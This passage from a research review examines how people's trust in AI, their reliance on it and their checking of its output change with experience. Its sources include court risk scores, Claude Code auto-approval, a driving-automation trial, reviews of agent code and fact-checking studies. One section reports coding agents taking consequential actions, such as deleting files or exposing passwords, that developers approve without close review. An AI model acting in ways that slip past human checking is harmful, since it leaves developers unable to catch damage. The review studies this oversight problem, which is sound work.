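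For the courts and Claude Code, a better explanation may be that someone other than the users set the initial level of reliance. Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a score, which probably made them use it more than they would have chosen to. Anthropic made manual approval the default, which keeps reliance below the level many developers want. In each case, people seem to have moved from the imposed level towards the one they preferred. This can happen even if nobody's opinion of the system's accuracy changes.

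Anthropic could test this explanation by giving a random half of new users auto-approval as the default and the other half manual approval. If people drift towards a preferred level of reliance, the groups should become more alike with experience, as reliance falls in the first and rises in the second. If people mostly keep the setting they are given, the difference between the groups should persist.

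The benefits and drawbacks of relying on the AI also differ between settings. Auto-approval immediately saves a developer from reading and confirming every action. A judge who follows a risk score saves little work, and the public may blame her if a defendant she released commits a serious crime. In the American survey, willingness fell most for personally meaningful tasks, where people may care more about doing the work themselves than they would with a routine report.

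Access to other information may also affect reliance. In the credit-rating studies, extra information generally moved participants away from the AI's advice, although it helped them adjust towards the AI when the two were close. A professional usually has information about a case that the AI lacks, and may find more sources as she gains experience. This could lower her reliance over time even if the AI is good.

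None of these explanations has strong support yet, because the studies differ in too many ways at once. Much research on delegation also measures preferences only once. For example, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people once about hypothetical everyday scenarios. It calls for longitudinal studies of whether users keep the same limits on AI after it succeeds or fails at a task they gave it.

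### Why trust and reliance take different paths

People often have aims that the AI does not account for. The logistics experts trusted their planning system but still overrode some of its correct decisions to protect colleagues. A researcher who scored them only against the best delivery plan would count this as underreliance. But if an efficient route exhausts drivers and makes them ill or leads them to quit, overriding the system may be better for the company.

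The same thing can happen in a courtroom. Suppose a judge expects nine times as much blame for releasing someone who commits a crime as for detaining someone who would not have. To minimize expected blame, she should release only defendants whose risk is below 10%, because at 10% both choices carry equal expected blame (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If a score puts a defendant's risk at 15%, she can trust it completely and still detain him. After a widely reported crime by someone on bail, she might expect even more blame for such a release and so release fewer people, although her trust in the score has not changed.

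Research on judges supports the general point. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignore the sentencing risk tool the state introduced in 2020, and argues that individual distrust cannot explain this. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who cites scores only when they support her decision will seem to rely on them, even if they never change what she decides.

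People can also use AI heavily while trusting it little. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026) summarises Ehrhardt's doctoral research, in which people often saw AI as riskier and less trustworthy than human experts but still preferred it in some situations. A person may consult a chatbot because no expert is available late at night, or because the question is embarrassing. Ehrhardt also found that trusting and accepting AI is not enough for people to delegate tasks to it; they must also be willing to transfer responsibility to a machine.

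People's reports of their own reliance may not match their behaviour. In a test of an AI agent for coordinating schedules, *DoubleAgents* (2025) found that users' ratings of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it handle planning rose from about 5 to 6.5. These ratings are evidence that users felt more at ease with the agent, but researchers would have to compare its suggestions with what users did to find out whether they accepted more of its mistakes.

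### How dropout can imitate growing trust

If the people who trust a tool least stop using it, average trust among the remaining users rises even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten drivers try a scheduling tool, and five rate their trust at 4 and five at 2, for an average of 3. If the five who gave it a 2 quit, average trust rises to 4, but only half the original group still uses the tool. A researcher who measured trust among remaining users and reliance among all ten would find that trust had risen and reliance had fallen, entirely because of who left.

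The study of gig drivers was similar in structure, because a driver who left counted as not relying on the tool but no longer contributed a trust score. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting estimated earnings. Drivers who saw daily estimates or cautiously worded ranges reported lower average trust than those who saw the basic version (3.08 and 2.77, against 3.16), but their reliance was much higher (about 59% against 32%). Fewer drivers dropped out of these two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that in the other groups, drivers who lost trust may have left instead of reporting it.

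Dropout probably doesn't explain the whole difference. On the first day, when dropout was still similar across the groups, average trust was already lower with daily estimates (3.06) and with cautiously worded ranges (3.22) than with the basic version (3.67). These designs may have led drivers to expect less of the tool, which made their expectations easier to meet. With so few drivers in each group, much of the difference could also be due to chance.

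The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code. In a hypothetical group of 96 new developers who never change their habits, 24 use auto-approval in half of their sessions and the other 72 use it in a tenth, so the average is 20%. If all 24 frequent users continue but only 8 of the others do, the average among the remaining 32 is 40%. This matches the rise in Anthropic's data without any change in individual behaviour. Selection would have to be very strong to produce the full rise, so some developers probably did change, but the published averages cannot show how many.

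New users can lower the average reliance on a product even as each experienced user relies on it more. Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and its number of users doubled between then and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the larger, more varied user base may be one reason for the shorter turns.

In the American panel, 57% of the original participants were missing from the last wave. The true decline in willingness was larger than reported if people who disliked AI were more likely to leave, and smaller if enthusiasts were. Ehrhardt's planned analysis compares each person's answers with that person's own average, so a change in who responds won't be mistaken for a change in attitudes, but it cannot show how the people who left would have answered later.

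The logistics interviews have a related weakness, since planners who strongly disliked the system may have left the job before the interviews. The Kentucky records are less vulnerable to this because a judge who ignores the risk score still has to decide on bail, and her decisions stay in the data.

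## Why people check the AI less as they get used to it

A person who comes to rely more on an AI may examine its output as carefully as before but accept more of it, or she may stop examining it, as Claude Code users can do when they switch to auto-approval. The two look the same until the AI makes a mistake, which only someone who is still checking has a chance to catch.

### When a check is worth the effort

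Checking takes time and attention, so nobody checks everything. A check pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Here *e* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *k* is the effort of checking. A user doesn't know *e*, so she acts on her own estimate.

In an invented example, a developer uses an AI to write small pieces of code. A check takes her 4 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each error she catches saves 200 minutes of repairs later. She starts out expecting errors in 10% of outputs, as firmly as if she had already seen 20 outputs, two of them wrong. If she then sees no errors, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate.

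| Outputs without a visible error | Expected error rate | Expected saving from one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 5% | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2 minutes |

After 40 clean outputs, a check saves no more time than it takes, and she has reason to stop.

Her estimate can also be too low because she misses some errors, and more experience won't fix this. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, so that a check really saves 6 minutes, but she catches only 60% of the errors and counts the rest as correct outputs. In the long run she sees errors in 3% of outputs, so a check seems to save 3.6 minutes. That is less time than the check takes, so she stops checking when she should have continued. She then learns of errors only if they cause trouble later and she traces them back to the AI. If she also loses some of her own skill, *d* falls and checking saves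 even less time.

A short session can easily miss this process. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 20 correct outputs in a row is 0.95^20, or 36%. More than a third of participants in a 20-decision study would therefore receive no incorrect outputs, and researchers couldn't learn how those people handle errors. If participants catch only 60% of errors, 54% would notice none. The developer in the example would still be checking after 20 clean outputs, so researchers who ended the study there would classify her as a careful user.

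Researchers usually make up for the shortage of errors by using an AI that makes more of them, as in the belief-updating experiment by Biswas and colleagues. But frequent errors also give people a reason to keep checking, so people may check more in these laboratory studies than in workplaces where errors are rare.

### Reasonable cuts, complacency and fatigue

If the developer's estimate of the error rate falls because the AI is accurate, checking less is reasonable. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes justify. It can happen because the estimate is wrong, like the 3% in the example, or because the developer's attention drifts without any decision to stop checking.

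Fatigue can reduce checking without changing a person's opinion of the AI. A tired person finds each check harder, so *k* rises, and she catches less when she makes one, so *d* falls. Rest should restore her checking, but it should not reverse a change in her opinion. Within one session, all of these processes can produce the same data, with people taking less time per case and agreeing with the AI more often.

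The idea of complacency comes from research on aircraft automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC-based flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

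After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation switched in reliability. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time. The simple checking rule doesn't fully explain it either. The rule predicts that people will closely monitor any system that fails often, but some people in the constant group had automation with low reliability throughout. Perhaps each switch reminded the other group that past performance was a poor guide.

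When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This result fits the rule better. Someone who is also steering and managing fuel has to take attention away from those tasks to look at the monitor, so *k* is higher. Many experiments on AI advice give participants only one task, which probably makes them more careful than a busy professional would be.

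Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They similarly concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid did not flag it or act on an aid's wrong advice. They argue that attention plays a central part in both problems, which would explain why telling people to be careful has so little effect.

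### Fatigue or growing trust

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the length of a typical experiment causes the overreliance that researchers find in it. The 47 participants each read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography. About half of the participants also saw coloured highlights on the words that influenced the prediction.

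The 50 tasks came in ten blocks of five, and the model was wrong once in each block. This kept its accuracy at 80% throughout and let the researchers measure overreliance ten times. One group did all 50 tasks in a single session, while the other took a break of at least an hour between blocks. If people accept whatever the AI suggests because long sessions tire them, overreliance should rise less in the group that took breaks.

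The regression in the paper gives these estimates of how often participants accepted the model's wrong answer.

| Condition | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| One session, with or without highlights | 47% | 60% |
| Ten short sessions, with highlights | 58% | 71% |
| Ten short sessions, without highlights | 56% | 51% |

Overreliance rose in every condition except the one with ten sessions and no highlights. Over the 50 tasks, people without highlights became about 11 percentage points more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10 in the single session and from about 51 to 26 in the short sessions. The short sessions may have been slower because participants did them on their phones. Participants may have sped up partly because they had practice reading biographies, but practice alone should not make them accept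 more wrong answers.

Splitting the work into ten sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. In the regression, overreliance was even higher in the ten-session groups, but the regression used averages for each condition and block. With only about 12 people in a condition, a few who trusted the model heavily would raise that condition's average in all ten blocks. When Zhang and colleagues compared participants' individual scores, they found no significant difference between one session and ten. The exception in the last row of the table could also be due to chance, and they advise caution about it.

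Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell fatigue from growing trust. An hour's break should have been enough to recover from five short biographies, so fatigue seems less likely. However, participants complained about the large number of sessions, and annoyance with the study, unlike tiredness from the task, may build up from one session to the next. The ten-session design may therefore have replaced fatigue with annoyance as a reason for careless work.

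Several well-known findings of overreliance come from experiments with designs similar to this study's, including Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews. If fatigue explains the rise, those experiments may overstate overreliance among people who consult an AI a few times a day. If growing trust explains it, they may understate overreliance among long-term users.

### A month with a partly automated car

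Drivers rest between trips, so tiredness within a session can't explain a change in their behaviour from one fortnight to the next. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and recorded their behaviour on camera. The car's Pilot Assist system controls speed and distance and keeps the car in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

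*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported that the longer the first ten drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. After errors in the video coding were corrected, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start.

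That figure appears to come from a different comparison. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed a later version of the same drivers' data, along with data from two new groups. In the last two weeks, the first group's odds of driving with both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, and about ten times as high as they had been with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks (95% confidence interval 3 to 33).

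The full trial covered 29 drivers. The table shows how much of their time on major roads they spent on distracting activities such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
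| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, but more distracted with it during the last two. A two-week trial of these drivers would have suggested that partial automation makes people more attentive.

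The evidence for this reversal is thin. The figures for the last two weeks come from one hour of Pilot Assist driving in group A and about 36 minutes in group B. For all distracting activities combined, the increase over time was statistically significant only in group B, where the odds rose by a factor of 4.4 (1.2 to 15.8). Some of the change may also be due to which drivers kept using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers used Pilot Assist cautiously at first and then gave it up, so less cautious drivers would account for more of the later data.

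Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. These drivers had newer software, which kept automated steering on in more places, and their training stressed the system's benefits. They also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that spending more time on roads where the system works well may have brought on distraction sooner. This group drove with Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks, so the averages would not show an early rise in distraction within that period. Because the groups differed in several ways at once, the trial's results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

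### Supervising AI agents

Software developers now face a similar problem with agents that write code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how 400 people reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, on GitHub. The data are records of 11,429 reviews over seven months, so they don't depend on what reviewers remember or admit.

The overall approval rate for AI-written changes rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Individually, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

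Yu and colleagues think habituation (reviewers approving by reflex after many good experiences) fits this pattern better than a justified rise in trust. They argue that someone with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Under the checking rule, however, a lower error rate is itself a good reason to inspect less. Comments are also an imperfect measure of inspection, because if agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would find less to comment on and approve more of it.

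The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But each reviewer's experience and the date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Workload is another possible explanation, since the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had a longer queue.

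In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. By design, the agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automatic check on two, and on the other two had a silent defect that the check did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

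People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that drop is real, it looks more like complacency than learning, because one correct output is weak evidence about an agent that has just failed. However, the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and participants who had seen a visible failure earlier in the session did no better overall than those who had not.

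The same paper reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some chose to check less when stakes were low or the AI had done well before. Others lapsed without meaning to and noticed only afterwards. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Because these are self-reports, they leave out any lapses the users never discovered.

Larger self-report studies suggest that checking depends on the kind of risk as well as the amount of experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review the code that AI agents write and the actions the agents take while writing it, such as running commands or reading files. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review can't replace checking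 these actions, because a deleted file or an exposed password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The checking rule predicts the opposite, since news of an incident should raise a developer's estimate of the risk. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more by habit. Each developer answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether they learned of incidents before or after they began approving actions without close review.

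In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' requests for permission. Respondents said their scrutiny varied with trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. If a tool learned from a tired user's approvals to stop asking, it would still not ask once the user had rested.

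### When less checking is the right choice

Checking less than on the first day can still be the right choice if errors are rare. Suppose the developer in the earlier example receives 1,000 outputs. If 5% contain errors, checking them all takes 4,000 minutes, catches 30 errors and saves 6,000 minutes of repairs. If only 2% contain errors, the same checks still take 4,000 minutes but save only 2,400, so she would do better to skip them.

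Researchers can call a drop in checking complacent only if they know the error rate, how often a check catches an error, and how much a missed error matters. Few of these studies measured all three. Zhang and colleagues knew the error rate, but their participants received a ten-euro voucher whether or not their answers were right, and the most accurate had a chance of five euros more. Working faster and accepting a few more mistakes may have been a sensible choice for many of them.

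The driving trial did not measure crashes often enough to estimate risk, and Reagan and colleagues consider it unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. Looking away for a moment should be less dangerous when the car keeps itself in its lane, but drivers may look away so much more that they lose the benefit. A driver also weighs the effort of watching the road mostly against the danger to herself, but a crash may injure other people too, so she may check less than is best for society even if that amount suits her.

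In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most programmers who missed a silent defect were confident that their code met every requirement. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result, so these programmers probably did not see themselves as taking a risk. Their confidence is the clearest sign that checking less is a mistake rather than a deliberate choice.

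Even when most checks are no longer worth the effort, a few still are, because they reveal whether the AI has changed. Suppose an update raises its error rate from 1% to 10%. If the developer checks every tenth output and catches 60% of the errors in them, she will catch the first error after about 170 outputs on average. If she has stopped checking, she will find out about the change only when an error causes damage.

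## How practice with the task and the AI changes the value of assistance

People who use an AI for months get better at their own work, which makes the AI's help less valuable to them. They may also learn which of the AI's answers to doubt, which makes its help more valuable.

The scan reader in the earlier example scored 70 alone and 77 with the AI. If practice raises her scores to 76 alone and 79 with the AI, the team improves, but augmentation falls from 7 points to 3 because she now finds many of the tumours that the AI used to point out. If she instead learns where the AI fails, and the team reaches the score of 86 worked out earlier while she still scores 70 alone, augmentation rises to 16 points.

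### Three waves of fact-checking

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the same fact-checking task in three waves, recruiting each time from the same online pool. Participants judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate, and they could search the web. Trained fact-checkers had already determined whether each of the 1,918 sentences was accurate.

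The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained for this task. It searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

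In the first wave, 475 people worked without assistance and were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, much more often than the AI. Jain and colleagues therefore tried routing, in which people decide the low-confidence sentences and the AI decides the rest. Routing was right on 89.3% of sentences, more than the AI alone.

The second wave tested whether the assistant could help people with sentences on which its confidence was low. Each of ten groups, averaging 72 people, saw either no assistance or one of nine versions of the assistant's output. Only one version significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. People who saw it were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without assistance (a figure caption gives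 69.3% for the unassisted group).

This version helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Also showing the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people perform significantly worse when the AI was wrong, so they gained little on average.

By the third wave, people without assistance had become much more accurate. The groups were also larger, averaging 471 people.

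| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance, all sentences | 75.1% | Not tested | 82.7% |
| No assistance, low-confidence sentences | Not reported | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and quotations, low-confidence sentences | Not tested | 73.3% | No detectable gain |
| Reasoning, verdict and confidence added, low-confidence sentences | Not tested | No detectable gain | 70.0% |

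On the low-confidence sentences, people working alone now did about as well as people with quotations had done in the second wave. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference (p = .647 in one test, which used majority votes and sentences with confidence up to 70%). Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together significantly lowered accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Showing only the reasoning and verdict had no significant effect.

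With majority votes from people who had no assistance, routing was still more accurate (90.3% of sentences correct) than the people alone (85.8%) or the AI alone (87.7%).

Simple arithmetic shows why routing kept its value when assistance did not. The 280 low-confidence sentences make up 14.6% of the total, so routing improves on the AI's overall accuracy by

0.146 × (people's accuracy on those sentences − 60.5%)

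Sending hard cases to individual people working without assistance adds 1.0 percentage point at the second wave's accuracy of 67.3% and 2.0 points at the third wave's 74.1%. The improvement that made the quotations redundant therefore also doubled this benefit. Both gains may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

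### Practice or a different pool of raters

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, but their appendix suggests it could also reflect a different mix of raters. The third wave was open to the whole pool, including people from the earlier waves, and participants could join more than one of its experiments. Some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Jain and colleagues describe the third-wave raters as higher performing but do not compare the same people's scores across waves.

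Dropout could therefore have raised average accuracy, as it could have raised average trust among the gig drivers. If half of the first group scored 67.5% and the other half 82.7%, and only the better half returned, the average would rise from 75.1% to 82.7% without any learning. Such a complete split is unlikely, but if less accurate participants were merely more likely to drop out, that could account for part of the rise.

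Majority-vote accuracy rose less than individual accuracy. It was 85.8% in the third wave and either 80.6% or 84.7% in the first, for which the paper reports both figures. A majority vote cancels out many individuals' careless mistakes, so part of the rise in individual accuracy may reflect fewer such mistakes. Practice or the departure of careless raters could have reduced them. The comparison is rough because the first wave collected more ratings per sentence.

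Who should get assistance depends on the explanation. If individual raters learned, an employer should withdraw assistance from each person as she improves. If weaker raters left, newcomers will still benefit from it. In either case, a design that worked for one group failed for a later group from the same pool.

The change in raters also affects the study's best result. Routing was right on 91.3% of sentences when people saw search results and quotations, and on 89.3% when they had no assistance. But the assisted verdicts came from a later round open to earlier participants, while the unassisted ones came from the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the assisted score. In the third wave, when both groups worked at the same time, routing was right on 90.5% of sentences with assistance and 90.3% without.

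### Learning where the AI fails

A user's mental model of an AI's errors is her idea of which cases the AI gets right and which it gets wrong. This model is more useful than an accurate estimate of the overall error rate because it shows her where to focus her effort, but it can go out of date when the AI changes.

An accountant who uses an AI to read invoices might learn that it often misreads handwriting. She could then read the handwritten invoices herself and accept its answers on the rest.

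| Type of invoice | Number | Old AI right | New AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, domestic currency | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Printed, foreign currency | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Handwritten | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 89 |

She gets 19 of the 20 handwritten invoices right, so the team scores 96 with the old AI (68 + 9 + 19). An update then raises the AI's own score from 85 to 89. If she keeps her old habit, the team's score drops to 90, because she still trusts the AI on foreign invoices and it now gets most of them wrong.

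If she discovers the change, she can read the ten foreign invoices herself and leave the handwritten ones to the AI. If she gets all ten right, the team is back at 96 with half as much reading. The update therefore helped someone who had learned the new pattern of errors but harmed someone who still relied on the old one.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team worse, if the AI starts making mistakes where users have learned to trust it. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old AI in the example got 85 invoices right and the new one gets only six of those wrong, all foreign invoices, its compatibility is 79/85, or 93%. Developers can make an update more compatible by penalising new mistakes during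 training, but this may reduce its accuracy.

Short experiments give people little chance to build a detailed mental model. In a random sample of 30 invoices, the accountant would see about three in a foreign currency. Even if somebody told her the correct answers, three cases would be weak evidence about that type of invoice. The AI also stays fixed, so participants never have to unlearn anything.

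A good confidence score can partly replace the user's own knowledge of which cases are hard for the AI. When Jain and colleagues used one to route sentences, nobody had to learn which sentences were hard for the AI, because low confidence identified them. But a company that updates the AI would have to check that the score still identifies the cases where people do better.

### Support agents during AI outages

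*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI that suggested replies during chats. An earlier version of the study, summarised in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of generative AI in software product management, covered 5,179 agents. The AI increased productivity, with the largest gains among newer and less-skilled agents, but it did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced agents.

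Newer agents could have produced this pattern by copying the suggestions without learning from them. Outages of the AI system provided a better test. During outages, agents who had been using the suggestions still worked faster than they had before the AI arrived. That would be unlikely if they had only copied the suggestions, so some of the benefit seems to have come from learning.

When people get better at a task while using an AI, the AI's measured contribution depends on the baseline. For example, a hypothetical worker solves 2.0 problems an hour before she gets the AI, 2.5 with it, and 2.4 during an outage several months later. The AI adds 0.5 problems an hour compared with her original rate, but only 0.1 compared with her current rate without it. The second figure makes the AI look nearly useless, even though she may have learned most of her added skill from it.

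Short outages can't show what would happen if the company withdrew the AI permanently. They also occurred in a job where the AI's suggestions served as examples of good replies, and workers may learn less from an AI that simply completes the work.

### Experienced developers who were new to the tool

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The participants were sixteen developers with far more experience of their work. They completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on others. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with models from early 2025.

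Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experience hardly corrected their estimate, probably because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

The developers' knowledge of their projects may help explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on kinds of tasks they had done before. Developers also found AI more useful for unfamiliar work, such as writing a type of test they had never written. This fits the fact-checking result that assistance helps people less when they can already do the task well.

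Inexperience with the tool might also explain the slowdown. Although 93% of the developers had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. But Becker and colleagues found that developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks per developer made no meaningful difference, and neither did more experience with Cursor, up to 50 hours.

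These checks are evidence against the idea that a few hours of practice would have removed the slowdown, but they are much weaker evidence about longer experience. The developers completed an average of 8.5 tasks with AI allowed, so the estimate that excludes the first eight must depend mainly on the few developers who completed many more.

There is even less evidence from beyond 50 hours of use. The paper originally reported a speedup of roughly 25% for the one developer in this group. A second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI slowed him down, and including him brings the estimate to roughly zero. Two people can't show whether most developers would eventually have become faster. Becker and colleagues add that even a real speedup among long-term users could be misleading if their skill without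 AI had declined.

### Better users or better models

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
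| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers may have learned to use AI well, but the tools had also improved, and both intervals for the second experiment include zero. The ten who returned may also not be typical of the original 16.

The larger gain among returning developers is also weak evidence of learning. The new developers weren't necessarily new to AI, and they came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. The returning group had only ten people, and the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely.

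The study's sample of developers and tasks was also skewed. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Both choices remove cases in which people expect AI to help most, so METR thinks the estimates probably understate the true speedup. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the skew worse.

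Some task selection also occurred in the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The same developer thought later models could do far more with less guidance.

Better models may make some of what users have learned less valuable. A developer who has spent months learning to write detailed instructions has a smaller advantage over a beginner once the model works well from a vague request. Long-term users may become faster even as the benefit of their experience shrinks.

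Developers' own estimates of how much faster they have become would not settle whether practice changes the value of AI assistance. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) warned that people have difficulty answering complicated numerical questions accurately. Participants in the original trial were wrong even about the direction of AI's effect on their speed. To separate the effect of practice from that of better models, researchers would need to compare beginners and experienced users on the same version of the AI.

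### Expertise in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users with different levels of knowledge across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script should apply.

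A model judged whether each session achieved its goal. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

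Better models probably don't explain this gap, because Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved similar work. The rating method may explain part of it. The model rated expertise partly by how precise the person's instructions were and by whether she corrected Claude or Claude corrected her. A competent person may look less expert in a session that goes badly, because Claude has more reason to correct her.

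These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that the least experienced support agents gained most, because Anthropic measured how often people succeeded with AI, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people improved when they received it. Suppose a novice could complete none of her tasks alone and completes 15% with Claude, while an expert could complete 25% alone and completes 33% with it. The expert succeeds more than twice as often with Claude, even though the novice gains almost twice as much from it. Anthropic has no data on how its users would have done without Claude, so its figures don't show who gained more.

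Success rates rose over the seven months among both software professionals and other users. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Users may have become better at directing the agent, but its models also improved, and people began using it for different work. Researchers can't separate these causes by following individuals, because the sample's 400,000 sessions come from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

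### When people choose how much help to get

Even if the AI never changed, frequent users might improve faster because they were more motivated to begin with. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) tested this with records from Lichess, a free chess website. After a game, players can ask a chess program to evaluate every move and show what they should have played. The study covers about 52,000 people and up to 50 of each person's games against computer opponents.

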